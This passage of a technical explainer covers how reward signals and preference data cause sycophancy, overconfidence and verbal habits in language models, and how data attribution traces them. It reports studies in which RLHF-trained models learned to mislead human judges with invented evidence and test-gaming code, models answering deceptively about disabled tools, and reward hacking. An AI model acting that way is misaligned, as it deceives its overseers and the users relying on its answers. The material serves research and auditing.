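A reward signal can favour almost any trait that happens to accompany approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly on users' "love" reactions. People tended to leave these at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly optimised version, which sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

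Overconfidence matters more in a pharmacy. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to answers and found that all five reward models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such rewards can teach a language model to sound certain whether or not it is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that found that reward models used for reinforcement learning similarly favour confident answers.

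Preference training can make a model overconfident even without rater bias. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3-4B trained on the same data with different methods. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, meaning the model was right about as often as its confidence implied, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. In the DPO pairs, the preferred answers were the dataset's labels and the rejected ones were wrong labels or blanks, so the choice did not depend on raters' tastes.

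A reward for correct answers alone also produced the most overconfident models in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), while rewards based on the Brier score gave good calibration. The Brier score penalises the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model is right 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.40 if it claims certainty and 0.24 if it claims 60% confidence. A reward that checks only correctness is the same in both cases, so it gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty.

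Length and layout can also affect the reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models that predict human preferences favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time, and traced such biases to the training data. Correcting the bias towards length can go too far. On school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues found that the oldest reward model in their study favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A developer who replaces an old reward model may therefore get fewer padded answers but more that leave out a necessary warning.

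Most worryingly, training may teach a model to persuade its raters of wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned bonuses for judging correctly.

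| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward from general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading questions, reward from judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |

The models' correctness barely changed. On the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points, and the share of wrong programs that people approved rose by 18.3 points. The reading model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests its judges tended to write. Its training reward came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, chosen to imitate how people checked the code, and not from human ratings.

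These models are small and old, and the judges worked under time pressure, so the figures are a poor guide to current products. But busy pharmacy staff might rate answers under similar conditions. If they approve a well-argued wrong answer about a drug interaction, it will enter the rating data as a success, and further training will favour similar arguments.

### When training makes a model more truthful

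By the same mathematics, if raters reliably reward corrections, the reward gap is negative and stronger optimisation makes the model less sycophantic, as in the last column of the pharmacy table.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, has reduced sycophancy in one model and increased it in another. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training. Sycophantic agreement fell about tenfold. In a second pair, sycophancy rose 3.6 times when DPO training turned Mistral-7B into Zephyr-7B. A developer can't assume either result without testing the model before and after training.

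To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's responses for it and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common in conversations with free users and 75% less common in those with paying users.

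OpenAI also gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for saying so. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tools that a task required, the model answered deceptively 11% of the time, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. When a question referred to a missing image, the rates were 9% for GPT-5 and 87% for o3. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, the standard version of GPT-5 also gave 44% fewer responses with a major factual error than GPT-4o, and the reasoning version gave 78% fewer than o3.

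OpenAI replaced safety training focused on refusing requests with training based on whether the answer itself is safe. In controlled internal experiments, this change made the remaining unsafe answers less severe and the model more helpful overall.

These results show what training can do when the reward measures honesty or safety more directly. They are weaker evidence about ordinary human ratings, because the sycophancy signal scored a specific fault rather than recording what users liked. GPT-5 also differed from its predecessors in many other ways, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the new rewards. The system card warns that reinforcement learning can teach a model to trick a fallible grader, and a model could learn to exploit a sycophancy score in the same way.

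Reducing flattery also made the model less popular with some users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. If the pharmacy chain corrects its assistant's sycophancy, staff may rate the assistant lower for the same reason, even though its answers have improved.

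## Finding the reward signal or rating practice behind a behaviour

If a replay shows that preference training made the pharmacy's assistant more agreeable, the chain still has to find out which part of that training to change. Several reward signals may have shaped the model, and ratings depend on who gives them and under what conditions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search, which began after the company's models started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, but OpenAI gave a more detailed account of how it traced the cause than it had for the GPT-4o update.

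### The goblin investigation

OpenAI first clearly noticed the growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in ChatGPT in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked them to include the word. Its use had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and no failed test or unusual training metric pointed to a particular change as the cause.

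Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that they were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore higher than in the rest of the traffic by a factor of

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

This narrowed the search but didn't identify the cause. Nerdy's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which OpenAI says partly explains the habit, and people who choose such a personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. But OpenAI suspected the training because mentions had increased over several model releases.

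OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task from reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. A signal unaffected by these words would do so in about half. How surprising 76.2% is depends on the number of datasets. If there were 21, for example, an unaffected signal would reach 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. The percentage also doesn't show how much higher the scores were. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, so the signal may have rewarded the playfulness rather than the word, though training would have made goblins more common either way.

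The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, so it did not explain why the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

The habit could then spread to later models, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on answers that mention goblins learns to mention them more often. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further searching identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

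### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt, reproduced by Willison (2026), that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. This suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users could compare the two versions.

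The comparison of rewards and the tracking during training are good evidence that the Nerdy signal helped cause the habit. They do not show how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from that signal and how much from recycled outputs, because OpenAI changed both at once and reported no training run in which it changed only one.

### Splitting the traffic and scoring matched answers

The pharmacy chain can investigate failure B in a similar way. It can start by comparing how often the assistant agrees with false claims across conversations grouped by job, language, subject or model version. It should calculate the rate per false claim, because otherwise the assistant will seem more sycophantic towards technicians who make more mistakes. Measures of verbal habits need a similar correction. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that some repetition, such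 as that of technical terms, is useful, and they recommend comparing a model's text with other text written for the same purpose and audience.

Next, the chain can write pairs of answers that differ only in the trait and score them under each reward signal. In OpenAI's case, one answer could say "a little goblin in the code" and the other "a small bug in the code". For failure B, one answer agrees that the two medicines are safe together and the other corrects the claim. The answers should match in layout as well as length, since *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type among the features that can affect reward models' scores. Tone is harder to match because agreement tends to sound warmer. Scoring a warm and a plain version of each answer would show whether the signal rewards the warmth or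 the agreement.

Suppose the chain had trained its assistant with three signals and now scores 200 such pairs. The figures are invented.

| Reward signal | Weight in training | Agreeing score minus correcting score | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ratings | 1.0 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Courtesy | 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Match with current guidance | 0.8 | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Total | | | +0.21 |

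The total favours agreement. It would still favour agreement by 0.16 without the courtesy signal, but would favour correction by 0.19 without the staff ratings. The weights matter because a strongly biased signal may have little effect on training if its weight is low. A chain that used DPO can score the pairs with the implied reward instead.

This method requires knowing which trait to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for unknown traits by generating possible explanations for a reward model's scores and filtering them with counterfactual tests. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one public reward model, it produced six suspected biases, including rewards for redundant detail, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Further training on data built from such findings made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues, which suggests at least some of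 the suspected biases were real.

### Retraining and searching later data

Retraining would test whether the scores correctly predict the effect of training. The chain would train two models from the same checkpoint, one with all the signals and one without the staff ratings, and compare how often each agrees with false claims. It should repeat both runs with several random seeds.

If the chain has also fine-tuned a newer model on the assistant's past answers, removing the ratings may not be enough. To separate the two sources, the chain could train four versions of the model: one with both the ratings and the recycled answers, one with neither, and one with each alone. A small chain may not be able to afford to train its full model four times. It could use a smaller model, although a habit may not spread there in the same way as in a large one.

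Recycled answers are easiest to find if every training example is labelled with the person or model version that wrote it. Without labels, the chain can search for distinctive phrases, as OpenAI did, but this only finds habits that someone has already noticed. No particular word marks agreement with a false claim, so a pharmacist or a second model would have to read the examples and check whether each claim was true.

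### Auditing how people rate

If the staff ratings are at fault, the cause may be the conditions in which people gave them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stress or distress can change what a rater prefers over time, and that raters under sustained strain might favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation.

Suppose strain affects a fifth of the ratings and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. Across all ratings, the preference for that answer rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the validating answer about 0.12 higher. At an optimisation pressure of β = 10, that difference multiplies the answer's odds by 3.3. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions does not remove the shift.

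People who work under the same conditions may also shift together, which makes the effect harder to detect. If 1,000 people each give one rating and work in groups of n, with a correlation of ρ between ratings within a group, the effective number of independent ratings is

1,000 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ratings come in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 ratings are worth about 48 independent ones. The standard error of a 50% preference rises from 1.6 to 7.2 points, so a 3-point shift would be indistinguishable from noise. Checking whether raters agree with one another does not help, because they may share the shift. Testing the reward model on ratings held back from training does not help either if the same people gave them.

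Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend looking for preferences that drift during a rater's session, change after a run of distressing prompts, or shift among many raters at once when the instructions or workload change. The case weakens if the drift disappears after controlling for prompt subject, model version and rating instructions. The audit needs a timestamp for each rating and preferably an anonymous code for each rater.

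The framework is still a proposal. Its numbers are illustrative, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material all day. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three checkpoints of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, to test whether the proposed measures of validating language are reliable. It could not show that the raters' state caused any difference. That would require rating logs, which outside researchers rarely have. The pharmacy chain has its own logs, and it could show staff the same few pairs of responses at the start and end of a shift to see whether their choices change.

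Another practice to check is letting people rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic, but they did not test it. Wu and colleagues summarise experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Participants preferred and trusted validating assistants more, although validating advice made them less willing to repair a conflict. This fits the conjecture, but a proper test would need other people to rate the same answers.

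The pharmacy chain could run this comparison by showing each pair of answers to the technician who asked the question, another technician and a pharmacist. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 62%, 54% and 41% of the time, respectively. The 8-point difference between the technicians would suggest an effect of rating one's own question. The 13-point difference between the second technician and the pharmacist would probably reflect the pharmacist's greater knowledge. Without the second technician, the chain could not separate these two effects.

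Asking raters for their reasons may not expose such biases. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that Meta's Llama uses considerably more often after training on human feedback, then found that human evaluators preferred texts with many of these words. The study did not establish whether this preference came from who the evaluators were or from the rating task.

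### When the preference data looks clean

Preference training can also increase sycophancy when no comparison in the data seems to reward it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints and training data. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study first answered correctly, challenged each answer with messages such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after preference training with DPO.

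For nearly half of the DPO pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. Blank and colleagues trained new versions on these pairs alone, once with the original labels and once with the labels reversed.

| Preference training | Correct answers abandoned under challenge |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| All DPO pairs | 32% |
| Large model's answers preferred | 35% |
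| Small model's answers preferred | 0.6% |

The prompts and answers were identical in the last two rows, so the choice of which model's answers to prefer caused the difference. When one model writes all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

ln(probability of the answer under the preferred model / probability under the rejected model)

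Training on this reward pushes the student towards whatever distinguishes the first model from the second, including behaviour that the answer pairs never display. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase that DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected answers contributes to the effect.

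Someone who read the data would probably have concluded that it wasn't causing the sycophancy. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in wrongly. When a language model scored every pair, it rated 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. On the surface, the data discouraged sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method ranked as most responsible for sycophancy did not reduce it.

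Auditors who read the data can therefore find a visible habit, such as mentioning goblins, but cannot show that a dataset is safe. They should also record which model wrote each answer, test those models for the behaviour and, if possible, retrain with answers from different models or with reversed labels. Blank and colleagues recommend using preferred and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge choose among answers from a large pool. Tülu 3's developers used a pool, and sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

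The students had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and came from two model families, and the test covered one kind of sycophancy. The pharmacy chain will probably avoid this particular problem if one model writes both answers in each pair and staff choose between them. The problem would arise if the chain saved money by dropping the staff ratings and automatically preferring a large model's answers to a small one's.

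## Finding the training examples behind a behaviour

Suppose the pharmacy chain has traced failure C, in which the assistant explains how to hide missing opioid tablets, to its fine-tuned checkpoint. The cause is probably somewhere in several thousand old advice-line replies. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, so a pharmacist can start with the examples that probably contributed most instead of reading them all.

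The most direct way to measure how much a training example contributes to a behaviour is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the behaviour before and after. Doing this for each of 5,000 examples would take 5,000 training runs, and the effect of removing one example would usually be smaller than the variation between random seeds. Attribution methods use a single trained model to try to predict the result of that retraining.

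### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more in training. The behaviour has to be expressed as a number, such as the loss on a particular harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more probable. The calculation uses the gradient of that loss, g(behaviour), and the gradient of the loss on the training example, g(example). It also uses the Hessian, H, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction.

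At the end of training, the pulls of all the examples on the weights roughly balance. If one example gets a little extra weight, ε, the model's weights shift until the rest of the data pulls back equally hard. They move far in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and only a little where it curves steeply. The shift is −ε × H⁻¹ g(example), which gives

change in loss on the harmful answer ≈ −ε × g(behaviour) · H⁻¹ g(example)

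Because of the minus sign, an example with a positive product lowers this loss and makes the harmful answer more likely.

A hypothetical model has only two weights. The gradient of the harmful answer about hiding tablets is (1, 0.5), and the Hessian is diagonal, with entries 1 and 4. One advice-line reply explains how to correct a stock count, and another explains how to report a theft.

| Reply | Gradient | Plain product | With the curvature correction |
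|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a stock count | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.8 + 0.3/4 = 0.875 |
| Reporting a theft | (−0.2, 1.0) | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 | −0.2 + 0.5/4 = −0.075 |

Correcting for curvature changes the sign of the theft reply's estimated influence. The reply resembles the harmful answer only in the direction where the loss curves four times as steeply, so that resemblance counts for a quarter as much. In the flatter direction the reply has the opposite effect, which now outweighs the resemblance. A developer who ranked the replies by plain products might delete the theft reply, but the corrected estimate suggests that deleting it would make the harmful answer slightly more likely.

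For a real model, the Hessian is far too large to compute. Even a small adapter with 98,000 parameters has a Hessian with about 9.7 billion entries. Researchers often use EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian one layer at a time, using much smaller matrices. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change in the data is tiny. Fine-tuning often stops earlier, and deleting a fifth of the examples is a large change, so the scores are only predictions.

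Choosing the behaviour to trace also takes some care, because a harmful answer contains more than the harm, such as ordinary English and the form of advice. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions from a misaligned model and had a second model score their alignment. They subtracted each question's average score from the scores of its answers and weighted each answer's gradient by the result. This cancelled out whatever the ten answers had in common and left the difference between better and worse answers.

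### Cheaper scores

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and divides the plain product of the two gradients by their lengths, so only their directions matter. The two replies above score 0.98 and 0.26, so the theft reply still has the wrong sign. Such mistakes may matter little in practice, since Paulo and colleagues found EK-FAC only slightly better than gradient similarity on three datasets.

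Storage is another problem, because an uncompressed gradient is as large as the part of the model being trained. Reddy and colleagues' method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses each layer's gradient into a 32-by-32 table by random projection. It then approximates the table as one column multiplied by one row, which reduces the numbers stored from 1,024 to 64. The method calculates gradients only in the last four blocks of the network, which saves most of the computation.

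Activation probes avoid gradients altogether. A probe is a direction v in the model's internal state that corresponds to a trait, such as malice. One common score is

v · (state for the training answer − state for the model's own answer)

An example scores highly if its answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer to the same prompt. This comparison is useful because training on an answer the model would have written anyway changes the model little. A version that needs even less compute scores the example's answer alone.

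*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) showed that both scores roughly approximate a gradient-based one. The paper's full method keeps the gradients and the Hessian but measures each example's influence on the strength of a concept, such as "evil", instead of on the wording of one answer. In one test, a model's violent advice about revenge also mentioned identity verification and free-speech laws. The ordinary influence function pointed to training material about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the concept-based version pointed to material about criminality, conspiracy theories and oppression.

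The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples. The times for the last two don't include estimating the Hessian.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Probe, training answer only | 57 |
| Probe, with the model's own answer subtracted | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

Kowal and colleagues then took four datasets in which half the examples were bad, removed the high-scoring examples, and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. Concept Influence worked best throughout. The probes did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice, but the one that needed the least compute sometimes failed completely on mathematical mistakes. However, that probe did best on a real dataset of human-written conversations. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest matched the instruction-following score from training on the full dataset, and lowered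 the "evil" score from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) presents a more elaborate concept-based score. The researchers fitted a simple regression that predicts Llama-3.2-3B's refusals from 75 internal features, then calculated how one training step on each of 200 examples would change the regression. Leaving out examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 points over training on all of them. However, on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the regression predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. It therefore probably misses much of why an example matters.

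### Removing the most influential bad advice

Paulo and colleagues tested influence scores on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that follows training on bad examples from a narrow domain. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, removed a fifth of them, chosen in different ways, and trained the model again. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a public classifier of harmful text.

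| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The scores contain information, because removing different fifths of the same bad dataset changed the result by about 15 points. They are much less useful for fixing the dataset. Even without the most influential fifth, training on the remaining, lower-scoring examples still made two in five answers misaligned. Training on only 5% of the data, even when chosen at random, produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it.

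WildGuard had a disadvantage in that comparison because every example was bad, so Paulo and colleagues repeated the test on a mixture of half good and half bad advice. They used the AUC to measure how well each method separated the two. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard reached 0.9998 and EK-FAC 0.9171, but WildGuard was no better than EK-FAC at choosing examples whose removal changed the model's behaviour.

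It is still unclear what makes an example influential. Confident and plainly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting examples by those qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. Part of the effect may come from how strongly the models learned from the examples. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad answers about careers just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full dataset.

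Calculating influence scores requires access to a model's weights, which a developer who fine-tunes through a provider's service may not have. The pharmacy chain could calculate scores on an open model instead, but those scores may not apply well to its own model. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models, filtering generally had a smaller effect than with OLMo's own scores. For car advice, the rank correlation between most models' scores was 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

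### Filtering ordinary training data

Reddy and colleagues first checked whether gradients connect insecure code with the unrelated harmful answers it leads to. They compared 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matching secure examples with harmful answers from models already fine-tuned on the insecure ones. The AUC, which is the probability that an insecure example outranks a secure one, was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. The Qwen result is too weak to identify individual examples reliably.

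The researchers then applied SimpleLoRIF to Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. Calculating the compressed gradients took 61 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. They compared each example with 43,469 unsafe answers from another collection, removed the 20% with the most similar gradients, and called the resulting dataset SafeTulu.

The next table shows how often an attack succeeded against models trained on each version. The attack searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

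| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a language model reading for safety | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 22%, is the relative change in the attack success rate for Qwen, which fell 10.7 percentage points, from 47.7% to 37.0%. The relative fall for the 8-billion-parameter model is larger, but removing random examples produced a fall almost half as large. A second attack, which builds up to the harmful request over several turns, also succeeded least often against SafeTulu, though by only 3 to 7 points. The models' scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding mostly changed little.

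All the gradients came from Qwen 3 0.6B, yet the scores helped models of other families and sizes. This seems to conflict with the partial transfer that Paulo and colleagues found. Perhaps scores from different models are fairly consistent about which kinds of example in a varied dataset are risky, but less consistent about which of several thousand similar pieces of bad advice matter most.

Much of what SimpleLoRIF removed looks harmless. One removed conversation was just a user saying "hi" and the assistant offering to help. In one set of mathematics problems, SimpleLoRIF removed solutions containing a Python error message at 1.71 times the set's average removal rate. It often removed simple requests to write a Python function, and story problems, such as one about the age of a cherry tree. It tended to keep algebra with explicit steps and problems that need calculus.

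Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, which would matter for an advice line where pharmacists answer briefly. They call these patterns only suggestive, and they did not remove one kind of example at a time and retrain the model. SimpleLoRIF also removed about 40% of two safety-training collections, including at least one short refusal, so the gradients may reflect the subject of a request as well as the harm in the answer.

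### Preference pairs

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, Goodfire, 2026) adapted activation probes to preference training and used them to investigate a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

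To find the pairs responsible, the researchers calculated two differences in the internal state of the model from before DPO:

- **The change in behaviour:** the state for the harmful answer given after DPO minus the state for the earlier refusal, averaged over 150 prompts.
- **What each pair teaches:** the state for the preferred answer minus the state for the rejected one.

A pair scores higher the more closely the two directions match. The highest-scoring pairs mostly had prompts that asked for explicit or insulting material and gave detailed instructions about tone and format. In each of the top five, the preferred answer provided the material and the rejected one was a refusal.

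Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 378,000 and repeating DPO reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly lowered the mathematics score. Scoring all the pairs with an existing probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that read each pair. The two more expensive methods did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

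Twenty language models had written the answers in the training pairs, so a developer could also trace the fault to particular models. Dropping every pair that involved the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84%. However, each ranking method produced a different four, so a developer would have to test several sets by retraining without each one.

This attribution method failed to reduce sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' experiments. They also tried a method that selects pairs likely to act on a model like a hidden instruction. With OLMo's usual settings, training on the 25,000 pairs this method ranked as most sycophantic made the model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs. Training on about 75,000 random pairs made the model as sycophantic as the original, so more than 70% of the dataset could be removed at random without changing the model's sycophancy. When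 each pair contributes a little of the same signal, the behaviour can't be traced to a small set of pairs.

Developers can also screen preference pairs for problems before training. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* does this by grouping the data by concept. In its case studies, DPO on two public datasets improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests.

### When removing examples changes nothing

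In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found a similar problem with supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven habits that appeared, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and refusing harmful requests. For each habit, they ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For every habit except refusal, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random.

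One habit was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained similar wording, yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say this less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type. Models fine-tuned only on coding problems also developed most of the habits, though some were weaker and refusal did not increase.

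Rosser and Lee think that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of behaving like an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brought them out. If so, attribution within the fine-tuning data can't find where the habits came from. Their experiments used a small adapter and about 1% of the original dataset, so full training might give different results. The exception for refusal is encouraging for the pharmacy chain, because weakened refusals are the likelier explanation of failure C.

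To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
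| Change in internal state | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the examples | 97% | 0% |

Here the language model did best and the influence function barely beat chance. The bad advice was easy to recognise by reading, unlike most of the examples in Tulu 3. A developer who suspects that the data contains openly bad answers should therefore start with the simplest method, which is to have a person or a language model read it. Gradients and probes are more useful when the reader finds nothing wrong.

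### Answers generated during training

In online reinforcement learning, the training data consists of answers the model writes during training, and a reward determines which of them to reinforce. Tracing a behaviour therefore requires searching these answers. Nautiyal (2026) tested whether existing attribution methods can do this in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*.

Nautiyal taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples introduced the link, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, some answers containing "QZXBT" received a bonus, so Nautiyal knew exactly which answers an attribution method should find.

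About 40% of the answers the methods ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, without any reference to "QZXBT", did about as well in all three training runs.

The training algorithm, GRPO, explains this. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers have rewards of 9, 1, 1 and 1, their weights are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If all four have the same reward, their weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The bonus made rewards differ, so the steps with a bonus tended to have large gradients regardless of what the model learned from them.

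Scoring individual answers did not solve the problem. Fluency, measured by the probability the model assigned to each answer, predicted which answers contained "QZXBT" at least as well as the gradients did. After Nautiyal corrected for fluency, the AUC for gradient direction was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs. With fresh answers from the second model, its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. A developer who ran the test only once could have concluded either that gradient direction helps to identify these answers or that it does not.

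The only consistent signal was the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens, which matched the behaviour in all three runs. This suggests that it may be better to score short passages than whole answers. Nautiyal used one small model and one artificial habit, and it isn't clear that scoring short passages would work for something like sycophancy, which affects the whole answer.

The experiment's logs stored only codes derived from the answers, so Nautiyal had to generate new answers for the answer-by-answer analysis. A developer who uses online reinforcement learning should therefore save the full text of every generated answer with its reward and training step.

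### Training a model to name its sources

In the DEBUGLM method, Mo and colleagues used each training example in two forms to teach models to name the dataset behind an answer. One form was the ordinary prompt and answer. The other added a special marker before the prompt and the name of the source dataset after the answer.

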